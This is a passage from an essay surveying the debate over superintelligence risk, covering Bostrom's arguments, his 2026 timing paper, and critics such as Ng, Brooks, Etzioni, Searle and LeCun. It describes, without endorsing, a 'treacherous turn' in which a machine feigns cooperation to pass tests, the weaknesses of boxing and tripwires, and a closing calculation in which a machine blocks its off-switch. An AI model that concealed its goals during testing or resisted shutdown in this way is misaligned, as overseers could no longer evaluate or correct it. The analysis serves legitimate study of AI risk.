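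Bostrom's catastrophe requires a machine that nobody can stop, because a paperclip machine with equally clever rivals would have to bargain with them. In 2003 he thought that the step from human-level machines to superintelligence might take "a matter of days rather than years". In that case, the leading project would be far ahead before its rivals had begun the same step. He expected its machine to be able to invent weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power, and to persuade people or block their interference. He later called a superintelligence with no serious rivals a "singleton", because it could decide policy for the whole world.

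If machines take years to reach superintelligence instead, several may arrive close together, and other people will have had time to react. Bostrom admitted in 2012 that rivals complicate his argument about convergent means "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". A late starter, for example, might find everything worth having already taken.

### Saying what people want

If a superintelligence will achieve whatever goal it has, its makers need to choose that goal carefully. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay on *Superintelligence* for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, describes three ways the book says they could fail disastrously. In "perverse instantiation", the machine achieves its goal in a way that horrifies the people who set it. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make them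 happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. In "infrastructure profusion", a machine turns everything it can reach into equipment for some harmless purpose, as in the paperclip example. In "mind crime", the machine harms conscious beings inside its own computations, for instance by simulating people in enough detail that they can suffer and then deleting them.

Yudkowsky had used a similar example in 2008. According to an older version of the LessWrong page, his machine aims to increase the number of smiles and ends by "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". The example repeats Wiener's monkey's paw comparison with a wish that sounds generous.

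The superintelligence in these stories would know that nobody wanted the electrodes. But that knowledge would affect what it does only if its goal were to do what people meant, and the programmers gave it a different goal. Bostrom therefore thinks that people must get the goal right before the machine is intelligent enough to recognize a mistake in it, because after that the machine would have a reason to keep the goal it has.

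### The treacherous turn

Engineers normally find mistakes by testing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines years in which machines become safer as they become more intelligent. Cars, for example, crash less often as their software improves. Developers then test a much more intelligent machine in a closed environment. It is helpful and cooperative, so they let it out.

A paperclip machine that was still weak would cooperate until nobody could stop it, because if it revealed its goal, people would switch it off and it would make no paperclips. Bostrom had described the same behavior in 2012, using a machine whose goal was to calculate the decimals of pi. It would cooperate for as long as that got it the most decimals. If it found that it could get more by destroying the human species, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn", though its goal would be the same.

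Suppose developers think their machine is equally likely to be safe or only pretending to be safe. A safe machine always passes their test, and a pretender skilled enough to recognise the test passes 99 times in 100. If the machine passes, the chance that it is a pretender falls only from 50% to about 49.7%. If a pretender would be clumsy enough to pass only half the time, the chance falls to 33%. Tests are therefore least informative about the machines that are best at pretending, which are also likely to be the most dangerous.

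This also gives some reason for hope. If machines improve gradually, developers will probably see machines that pretend badly before they see ones that pretend well, which would give them a warning. They would have to take the warning seriously, because simply retraining the machine until it passed their tests might make it better at pretending.

### Two kinds of remedy

Bostrom divides the possible safeguards into controlling what the machine can do and choosing what it wants.

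Developers could limit a superintelligence by keeping it in a sealed computer, making it less intelligent than it could be, rewarding it for good conduct, or installing tripwires that shut it down at the first sign of trouble. Bostrom thinks these measures are worth having but does not trust them to work for long on their own. A sealed machine is useful only if people read its answers and act on them, which lets it influence the outside world. Rewards work only while people are strong enough to withhold them. A machine with its intelligence limited enough to be safe may not be useful enough to build, and a rival could build a more intelligent one. Such limits might give developers more time, but they would still need to get the machine's goal right before relaxing them.

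Wiener thought that people might correct a wrong purpose as long as they could still interfere. Bostrom believes that a superintelligence would have both a reason and the means to prevent interference, so he focuses mostly on choosing its goals.

One way is to write the goals down directly, as Asimov did with his Three Laws, but this has the same problem as the smiles example. Developers could also give the machine very modest ambitions, or start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a detailed computer copy of a human brain, and make it more intelligent. Bostrom is most interested in an indirect method, in which the machine's goal is to work out what people would want and then act on it. He had suggested something like this in 2003, when he proposed asking a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we were more intelligent and had thought about it for a very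 long time. Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in 2004.

Bostrom's indirect method is circular, though less so than Good's plan to ask the machine how to control it. The programmers need not know everything that people value, but they must still get the machine to pursue the right question, and they must decide whose wishes count and what it would mean for those people to think for longer.

If designers succeed in giving a superintelligence friendly goals, its resistance to changing them becomes an advantage. Bostrom compares this to friendship. Someone who cares about you does not try to become a person who wants to hurt you, and a friendly superintelligence would want to stay friendly. The danger is that a machine with a goal that is only nearly right would resist changing it just as strongly.

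### Would a very intelligent machine become good?

Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understands a moral truth will be motivated to act on it. If they are right, a superintelligence might learn that killing people is wrong and stop wanting to do it.

Bostrom has several replies. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, the machine could know all about morality and not care. If he was wrong, the machine might still have a desire strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs. Danaher observes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) that Bostrom relies here on stable, overwhelming final goals and seems to claim only that a machine *could* have them.

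Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who plans his life sensibly except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around it. A machine might similarly lack whatever faculty lets people appreciate moral truths and still be very good at achieving its goals.

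Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the standard argument does not use this narrow definition consistently. People who warn that machines will overtake humanity mean general intelligence of the human sort, but when they say that intelligence can be combined with any goal, they mean only skill at finding ways to achieve it. A machine with general intelligence could presumably reflect on its goals, as people do, and might reject a silly one. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument is unsound on either meaning, though they accept that a machine with merely instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

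Critics are right that "intelligence" must keep one meaning throughout the argument, but Bostrom can probably keep the narrow one, skill at achieving goals. A machine does not need to question its goals in order to invent weapons, predict what governments will do and design better machines. It could also reflect on its goal and keep it. Plenty of people understand the case against eating meat, cannot answer it and go on eating meat. A machine built to make paperclips would have even less reason to change, because it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result.

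A more serious problem is that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible. To conclude that superintelligence is dangerous by default, Bostrom must also claim that bad goals are likely. He supported this claim in 2012 by saying that it is probably technically easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This was reasonable when people expected programmers to write the goal down. It is less obvious now, because developers train the leading systems on vast amounts of human writing, which expresses human values far more often than goals like maximising paperclips. A system trained in this way could still acquire the wrong goal, but a simple and alien goal is no longer clearly the easiest to produce.

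### From useful means to catastrophe

Instrumental convergence also shows less than people often assume. Bostrom claims that certain means would increase an agent's chance of reaching its goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that such arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers two philosophical accounts, one of which explains promotion in terms of probability.

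A student would be more likely to pass an exam if he stole the paper than if he did nothing, but he might do better still to study and avoid the risk of expulsion. Similarly, seizing the world's resources might help a machine more than doing nothing, but trading with people might help it more. An intelligent machine would choose the best means, so it might not seize resources even if doing so would be useful.

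Bostrom can reply that this depends on power. The student studies partly because someone might catch him cheating. A superintelligence with a decisive advantage would face no such risk and could take what it would otherwise have to buy. This is a good reply, but it makes the catastrophe depend heavily on that advantage. Without it, convergence gives a machine a reason to want power and often a reason to keep its agreements too.

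Bostrom's 2003 paper supports another objection. He wrote that a superintelligence might produce so much that "even a tiny share would be enough" to give everyone a very long and very good life. If so, its goals need not match ours closely. A machine that cared mostly about paperclips and very slightly about people could leave us the earth and use the other planets. Survival would then be much easier than Bostrom's argument suggests, provided that the machine cared about people in roughly the right way and not, for example, only about their smiles.

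Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, accepts that nobody yet knows how to solve some of the problems that progress in AI presents. But he distinguishes unsolved problems that we can rationally expect to solve from those that we cannot, and argues that the first kind should not delay AI. People have often solved engineering problems that looked hopeless, but usually after many failures, and Bostrom worries that a failure with a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. Agar's optimism is therefore most reasonable if people can make their mistakes on weaker machines.

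### Deep Utopia and the timing of superintelligence

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asked what people would do with their lives if everything went well, machines could do everything better and no practical problem remained. Čapek's Domin had promised that people would live only to perfect themselves, but Bostrom wondered what would be left for them to do, since a machine or a drug might perfect them too. The book covers danger much less than *Superintelligence* does, mainly because it assumes that people have already avoided it.

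Bostrom (2026) then made a more controversial argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objecting to comparisons between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A healthy person who plays roulette risks a life that was in no danger. But about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades anyway, so Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation.

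His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he supposes, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If launching it at once carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, people gain life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

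The 97% figure comes from a model with only two choices, launching now or never launching, so it is not advice. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait for machines to become safer, but those who wait too long die of other causes. He finds that a short delay is often best, and that it should come after developers have a machine capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". During the delay, developers could study the actual machine, and he expects safety to improve quickly for some months before progress slows.

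He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into the military. Governments might need a powerful control apparatus to enforce the pause, and a temporary ban might become permanent. These are real dangers, but he mentions the benefits of campaigning for a pause much more briefly.

The comparison with surgery is imperfect because a patient consents to his own operation, whereas launching superintelligence would affect eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Bostrom recognizes that their interests differ, and says that the best launch date would be earlier for the old and the sick than for the young and healthy.

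His treatment of safety tests is harder to reconcile with his own book. In the model, a machine with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so tests usually detect the most dangerous machines. The treacherous turn is a reason to expect a sufficiently clever machine to pass the tests even if it is dangerous. Developers might still detect the danger if they could examine a machine's workings directly as well as its behaviour, but the model's results depend on whether they can.

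Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, read Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing ahead, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. Bostrom limited the paper to the interests of people now alive, leaving out all future generations. When he introduced it online, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the question in terms of reducing existential risk as well, but had put this off and might never do it. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he apparently replied that he would not endorse its standpoint all things considered, and regarded it as one part of a fuller view.

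Future generations are a large omission for the philosopher who made existential risk a subject of study. If they count, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and a long delay could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Bostrom made this argument in 2003 and cites it in a footnote.

Still, he has changed his mind less than his critics suppose. In 2002 he noted that if we care especially about people now alive, an eighty-year wait for a good future would be an existential disaster. He ended his 2003 paper by recommending that we develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect humanity from other dangers such as nanotechnology. He has not withdrawn any premise of his argument that superintelligence is dangerous, and he still writes that launching it "entails substantial risk". But his emphasis has shifted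 from how superintelligence could destroy humanity, his main subject in 2014, towards the harm of delaying it.

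## The case against the warnings

Bostrom's recent concern that people could lose a great deal by waiting for superintelligence resembles one that critics of the warnings had raised years before. Some of these critics thought superintelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Others complained that the people raising the alarm did not know the subject, or that they were drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing. The critics seldom tried to prove that a superintelligence would be harmless, though several doubted that a machine without desires could turn on anyone.

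### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In early 2015 a journalist asked him about the warnings from Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng answered that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might settle Mars in a few hundred years and then find it crowded and polluted, but nobody could do anything useful about that now. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, and he did not know how to work on it productively.

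Ng kept using the comparison. In a written version, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Fortune (2016) reported that he told a San Francisco conference he did not mind other people forming committees on the question as long as he did not have to sit on one.

One objection to the warnings is that early safety work would not be useful. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who said in 2015 that designing safeguards for such machines was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. If nobody knows how a machine will work, a safety device designed for it probably won't fit. Solomonoff had wanted many people to start on the problems early, but Littman doubted they would have anything definite to work on.

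Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told everyone to relax in his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, published on Robohub in 2014, three weeks before Hawking's BBC interview. He wrote that a Roomba can find its way around rearranged furniture, avoid falling downstairs and circle over a dirty patch until it is clean. But he noted that it has no concept of a house and treats a person as one more obstacle, whereas even sheep know that people are special.

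Brooks thought the people giving the warnings had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. A program could pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, or that a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. He did not expect faster computers to close this gap. Aeroplanes had been flying for a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and they managed it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with the intentions of a lizard. This would have reassured Good less than Brooks intended, because Good thought most of the difficulty was in reaching the level of a lizard.

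Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and a great many people put the event 15 to 25 years after the time they were writing. He concluded that everyone was guessing. This is as good a reason to distrust Brooks's own claim, in the same essay, that malevolent AI is unlikely for a few hundred years as it is to distrust anyone who promises superintelligence in twenty years.

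### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI specialists when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition. The AAAI, the main American association for AI research, sent the question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it chooses for long and significant contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records that 80 of them (41%) answered. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

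Etzioni published these figures in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a 2009 AAAI panel that was also sceptical about both an intelligence explosion and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Hawking's co-author Stuart Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about dates, not about a threat. Bostrom had asked about the threat in a survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller that included the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

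Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Etzioni's headline therefore implied that Russell was unworried, although he had been voicing concern publicly for two years. Bostrom, too, thought the experts in his own survey should have given more weight to late dates. He had written that his argument did not assume people were "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

Dafoe and Russell also compared Etzioni's confidence with that of Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. An eminent expert can badly underestimate what is coming, but experts have also predicted advances too early, as Good did when he expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

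Etzioni responded by apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that scientists should assess claims about risk with data, but he did not explain how data about when superintelligence might arrive could show that it would be safe. Dafoe and Russell plainly won on this point, because superintelligence could still be dangerous even if it is probably more than 25 years away.

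Ng's claim about usefulness needs a different answer, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote one that revises his comparison. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are already spending heavily on making AI more capable. A fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This is a good answer if researchers can learn something useful about the safety of more capable AI before they build it. In 2015 it was not obvious that they could. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's main evidence that they could is the number of papers on AI safety, which doesn't show whether the researchers learned anything.

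### What the last ten years have shown

None of the 80 fellows Etzioni surveyed expected superintelligence within ten years. That period ended in March 2026, and superintelligence has not arrived. The fellows were right about that, as were Ng and Brooks.

The prediction that human-level AI was centuries away has held up less well. Ng pointed out in 2015 that translation programs had read far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people, and he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Developers then found a better design for neural networks and trained it on far more text. The resulting systems translate well and can explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander. Ng was partly right, since the new design mattered and people still learn from much less text than machines do, but the improvement took only a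 few years. Brooks's doubts about robot bodies have held up better than his doubts about machine understanding.

Expert forecasts have moved less than one might expect. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs this century, but thought it very hard to say when. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for this to become as likely as not. AI Impacts, a research group, later asked authors at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 738 researchers who answered in 2022 thought this as likely as not by 2060, and the 2,778 who answered in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, put the date at 2047.

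The newest forecasts disagree. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when machines would outdo even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. On the forecasting website Metaculus, about 1,900 people had predicted when the first general AI system would arrive, under a different definition, and their combined forecast in July 2026 was October 2032.

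The people who said "centuries" now look wrong to most forecasters, while those who told Etzioni "more than 25 years" will be right unless superintelligence arrives by 2041. Littman's objection has lost more of its force than theirs. In 2015 he could say that nobody had thought of the car that the airbag was meant for. Developers now have capable systems that they can examine and test, so they can work on safeguards for them, even if later models need different ones.

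### Famous people who do not write programs

Brooks complained in 2014 that the people speculating about malevolent AI were "in tech but not AI". Hawking, a physicist, worked in neither field. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, took up this complaint in research.

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) compiles a chronology of public statements made between 2014 and 2018 about AI as an existential threat, and follows them through the press and into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the famous people who made these statements "expanding experts", because they had earned their authority in one field and were using it in another. The study found that AI experts were largely missing from the debate, and recommended that governments bring them into policymaking. It also recommended research into the networks among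 the expanding experts and the origins of the institutes that study such risks.

The suspicion about networks has some basis. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Bostrom held positions at four such institutes, one of which he had founded. In a talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos says that Hawking and Musk popularised doomsday scenarios despite knowing little or nothing about AI programming. Another talk, *AI hype and experts* (2019), calls the data in Bostrom's book suspicious with regard to expertise. That may be a fair criticism of his surveys, but his argument does not depend on them.

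A chronology can show that officials took up a subject after famous people had talked about it, but it is much harder to show that the officials would otherwise have written something different. Some of the experts who seem to be missing may also have been involved but less visible. Russell, for example, wrote a 2014 article with Hawking, but the headline named only Hawking.

For the later thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain. They worried that hype would hurt their research, because the public might expect or fear more than they could deliver. Many also admitted slightly exaggerating their promises to get funding. This weakens the idea that governments need only listen to the people who build the systems, because those people also have incentives to describe AI in particular ways.

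The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, made the complaint in a less scholarly way. Every year it gave a mock Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed machines, for the worst anti-technology idea. ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse had won the 2015 award with 27% of a public vote. They beat nine other nominees, including campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons and states that had banned red-light cameras. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said that Hawking and Musk were pioneers of science and technology and not Luddites themselves. But he thought they had encouraged people who were, and that politicians would become frightened and cut support for research.

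ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, on a blog connected with a large society of computer scientists, called the prize "dumb". It also recalled that the main winners for 2014 were states that stopped Tesla, Musk's car company, from selling directly to customers. A year later, the prize labelled Musk himself a Luddite. Atkinson's worry was reasonable, since public fear has held back other technologies, but AI is clearly not short of money now.

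The warners needed AI expertise for some of their claims but not for others. A physicist is well qualified to say that the laws of nature allow better thinkers than the human brain. Philosophers are at least as qualified as programmers to judge whether great intelligence guarantees good goals. But people need technical knowledge to judge how soon machines smarter than humans might arrive, whether a machine that improves itself would keep finding improvements, and whether training can give it the right goals. Hawking was weakest on these questions. In 2001 he based his argument on how computers kept doubling in speed and memory, and an AI researcher could have told him that doubling a computer's memory does not double its intelligence.

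Knowing how AI works is different from knowing its dangers. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers with an expert on cement, who knows a great deal about buildings but not necessarily where to put the emergency exits. The comparison is fair, but it favors Yampolskiy's own field, AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, was more generous to the other side. Its *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks for dispelling myths about the latest systems, but complained that people were taking sides based on what the word "AI" reminded them of, such as films or their day jobs.

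AI researchers then began to give the warnings themselves. In March 2023, many leading researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, many of the field's best-known scientists signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's systems, became one of the most prominent people giving such warnings. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

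That survey may also have missed relevant experts. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her own invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her to do more work, and she suspected that habits like hers might skew the results.

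The complaint about famous outsiders fairly described much of the publicity in 2014, but it is out of date as an argument because AI experts now give the warnings, though other experts dismiss them. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who is at least as eminent as anyone who signed the statement, puts it at practically zero. Deferring to experts is not much help when they disagree this much, so people have to look at the arguments.

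### Tomorrow's doomsday and today's harm

Ng also objected that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). A 2023 editorial in Nature broadened this objection, telling readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called stories about existential risk fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the picture of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investors and weakening the case for regulation.

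People who make this objection often blame fiction. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. One interviewee, an academic, said the wonderful stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the dangers they describe very easy to talk about, but that this does not mean those dangers are the greatest risk. Brooks instead blamed a misunderstanding of recent progress, but he remarked that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer decides it cannot trust people and starts murdering them, had long played out the same fear. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, partly blames AI researchers, who have made bold predictions since the field began and have often stood to gain from them.

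Others object that the warnings neglect people who are already suffering. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the criticism that rich countries' fear of extinction means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which did their damage before today's language models existed.

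The objection that warnings about extinction distract from present problems is the best one, because it can be right even if superintelligence is both close and dangerous. Government officials have limited time, and attention to extinction leaves them less of it for problems such as biased software. The objection that the fear comes from fiction is weaker, because a fear can come from a film and still be correct. The fiction is also not all about revolt. The Robots in *R.U.R.* take people's jobs well before they rebel, and audiences who remembered only the uprising missed the job losses, which Ng thinks they should worry about.

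The philosopher Huw Price, who helped run two of the Cambridge institutes that study such risks, answered the editorial. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Hospitals admit many patients with chest pains who turn out to be well, because sending home one who is having a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. On this view, someone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction needs a far stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it.

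His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that the rubber seals in its boosters might fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was appalled by their advice. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

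Price suggests that people should demand at least the safety of commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. For eight billion people, a risk that small would mean 800 expected deaths, comparable to many ordinary dangers, while a 1% risk would mean 80 million. Even without counting future generations, a small disagreement about probability therefore matters a great deal.

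Price's reply would let someone demand that everyone drop their work by inventing a disaster big enough to make any probability worth attention. Price recognises this weakness and answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are nowhere near tiny. But Nature's editors and LeCun dispute those probabilities, so he has to decide which experts to believe before he can apply his principle. Bostrom argues that false alarms can do harm too, and counts the people who would die while waiting for the medicine that superintelligence might bring. Price's principle supports taking the risk seriously, but it does not determine how much money or time to take from other problems. Price would rather have the same people work on both, since regulators have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit what they can do later.

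In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the warnings divert attention from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. The University of Zurich, where both authors work, called this the first systematic data on the question.

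Another experiment suggests that warnings about extinction don't hold people's attention well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to find out which would move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that readers can hold only one fear at a time. They are less relevant to Nature's complaint, which was also about policy and serious public debate. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a committee that holds a hearing on extinction has less time for other subjects. To find out whether warnings about extinction have displaced other concerns in this way, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and newspaper pages, and estimate what would have filled them otherwise. A House of Lords committee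 concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and the sexual exploitation of children, but it also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

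## Must a machine want to rebel?

Another objection to the warnings is that machines do not want anything, so no machine could turn on its makers.

The objection that machines have no desires would be a good answer to *R.U.R.*, in which Radius, one of the Robots that Dr. Gall altered, resents his masters and leads the revolt. But Wiener, Bostrom and Hawking in his later warnings described machines that do harm without resenting anybody. Such a machine needs a goal only in the sense that a chess program has one when it picks the moves most likely to end in checkmate. The objection works against these three only if a machine could pursue a goal very competently and still have no reason to protect itself, gather power or resist correction.

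### Searle on real malice

The American philosopher John Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books in October 2014. He argued that an uprising of superintelligent computers is "not a real danger" because they literally have no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*).

Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for a mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People push notes under the door, and he looks up the shapes on them and copies out whatever shapes the book prescribes. His correspondents think he writes excellent Chinese, but he has no idea what he is telling them. Searle thought that computers are like this man. Applied to Bostrom, his argument is roughly this:

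1. A superintelligence would set out to destroy us only if it had a malicious motive.
2. The motive would have to be real, and not just something we read into its behaviour.
3. Only a conscious being can have real motives.
4. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
5. A superintelligent computer would therefore not set out to destroy us.

A reply on the Oxford University Press blog accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument but still rejects Searle's conclusion, because the example is entirely about inner experience. Searle grants that an unconscious computer can fly aeroplanes and win at chess. Pilots try to avoid heat-seeking missiles even though the missiles have no motives in his sense. MIRI complained in January 2015 that Searle's review had brought out real ambiguities in our ideas about minds but had hardly addressed Bostrom's argument.

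Searle's objection does work against films in which a computer becomes conscious and hates people. Čapek would have agreed with him on that point, since in 1935 he refused to believe that rebellion could awaken in cogwheels.

### Pinker and LeCun on the drive to dominate

Big Think's *Steven Pinker* lists a video in which the psychologist considers whether the fear of a machine rebellion comes from alpha-male scientists projecting their own psychology onto machines. Some scientists may be doing this, but their belief that machines could rebel may still be true.

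*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, gives a fuller argument. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the goal itself has to come from elsewhere. People assume that intelligence and ambition go together because natural selection gave animals the goal of surviving, and our own ancestors also used their intelligence to dominate one another. But female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Males of both species fight mostly over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They argue that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve, so it can serve whatever goals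 people set for it.

Most of LeCun and Zador's argument is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They draw an optimistic conclusion from it because they assume that people will give machines the goals they intend, and that a machine with a harmless goal will not seek survival or power as a means of achieving it.

*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, examines whether selection could give AI selfish drives. Butler noticed in 1863 that people keep and improve the machines that serve them. Such selection should mostly favour obliging machines, much as breeders have made dogs friendlier than wolves. But developers also reward AI systems for finishing tasks, and a system that gives up easily finishes fewer, so developers could select for stubbornness without meaning to.

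### The disputed premise

The standard reply to LeCun is that a machine can come to want to survive without anyone building in that wish. Geoffrey Hinton gave this reply when a journalist asked him whether Anthropic's model Claude had a survival instinct. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

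Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the same journalist that this assumption about how intelligence works is wrong. If someone asks her for a cup of coffee, she said, she does not start by gathering all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop her. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people. In *What Does AI Want?*, he distinguishes the drives of evolved creatures, which are non-negotiable and stay the same in every situation, from the targets of digital systems, which are narrow and depend on context. His *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human Progress, adds that people control the goals of a properly designed system from outside.

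The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a body, with parts that depended on one another and would fail unless the machine kept them going. Such a machine would put its own existence before its assigned task, and might ask to wait until tomorrow because it was overheating. This is a plausible account of caring, but a machine can protect itself without caring about survival, as a laptop does when it dims its screen to save its battery.

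A machine could resist being switched off without fearing death or wanting power. Suppose it scores 1 for finishing a job and 0 if someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 50% chance that someone will press it. If it blocks the switch, the chance falls to 10%. Blocking the switch raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.9, so a machine that maximizes its expected score will block it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result of this kind in 2024.

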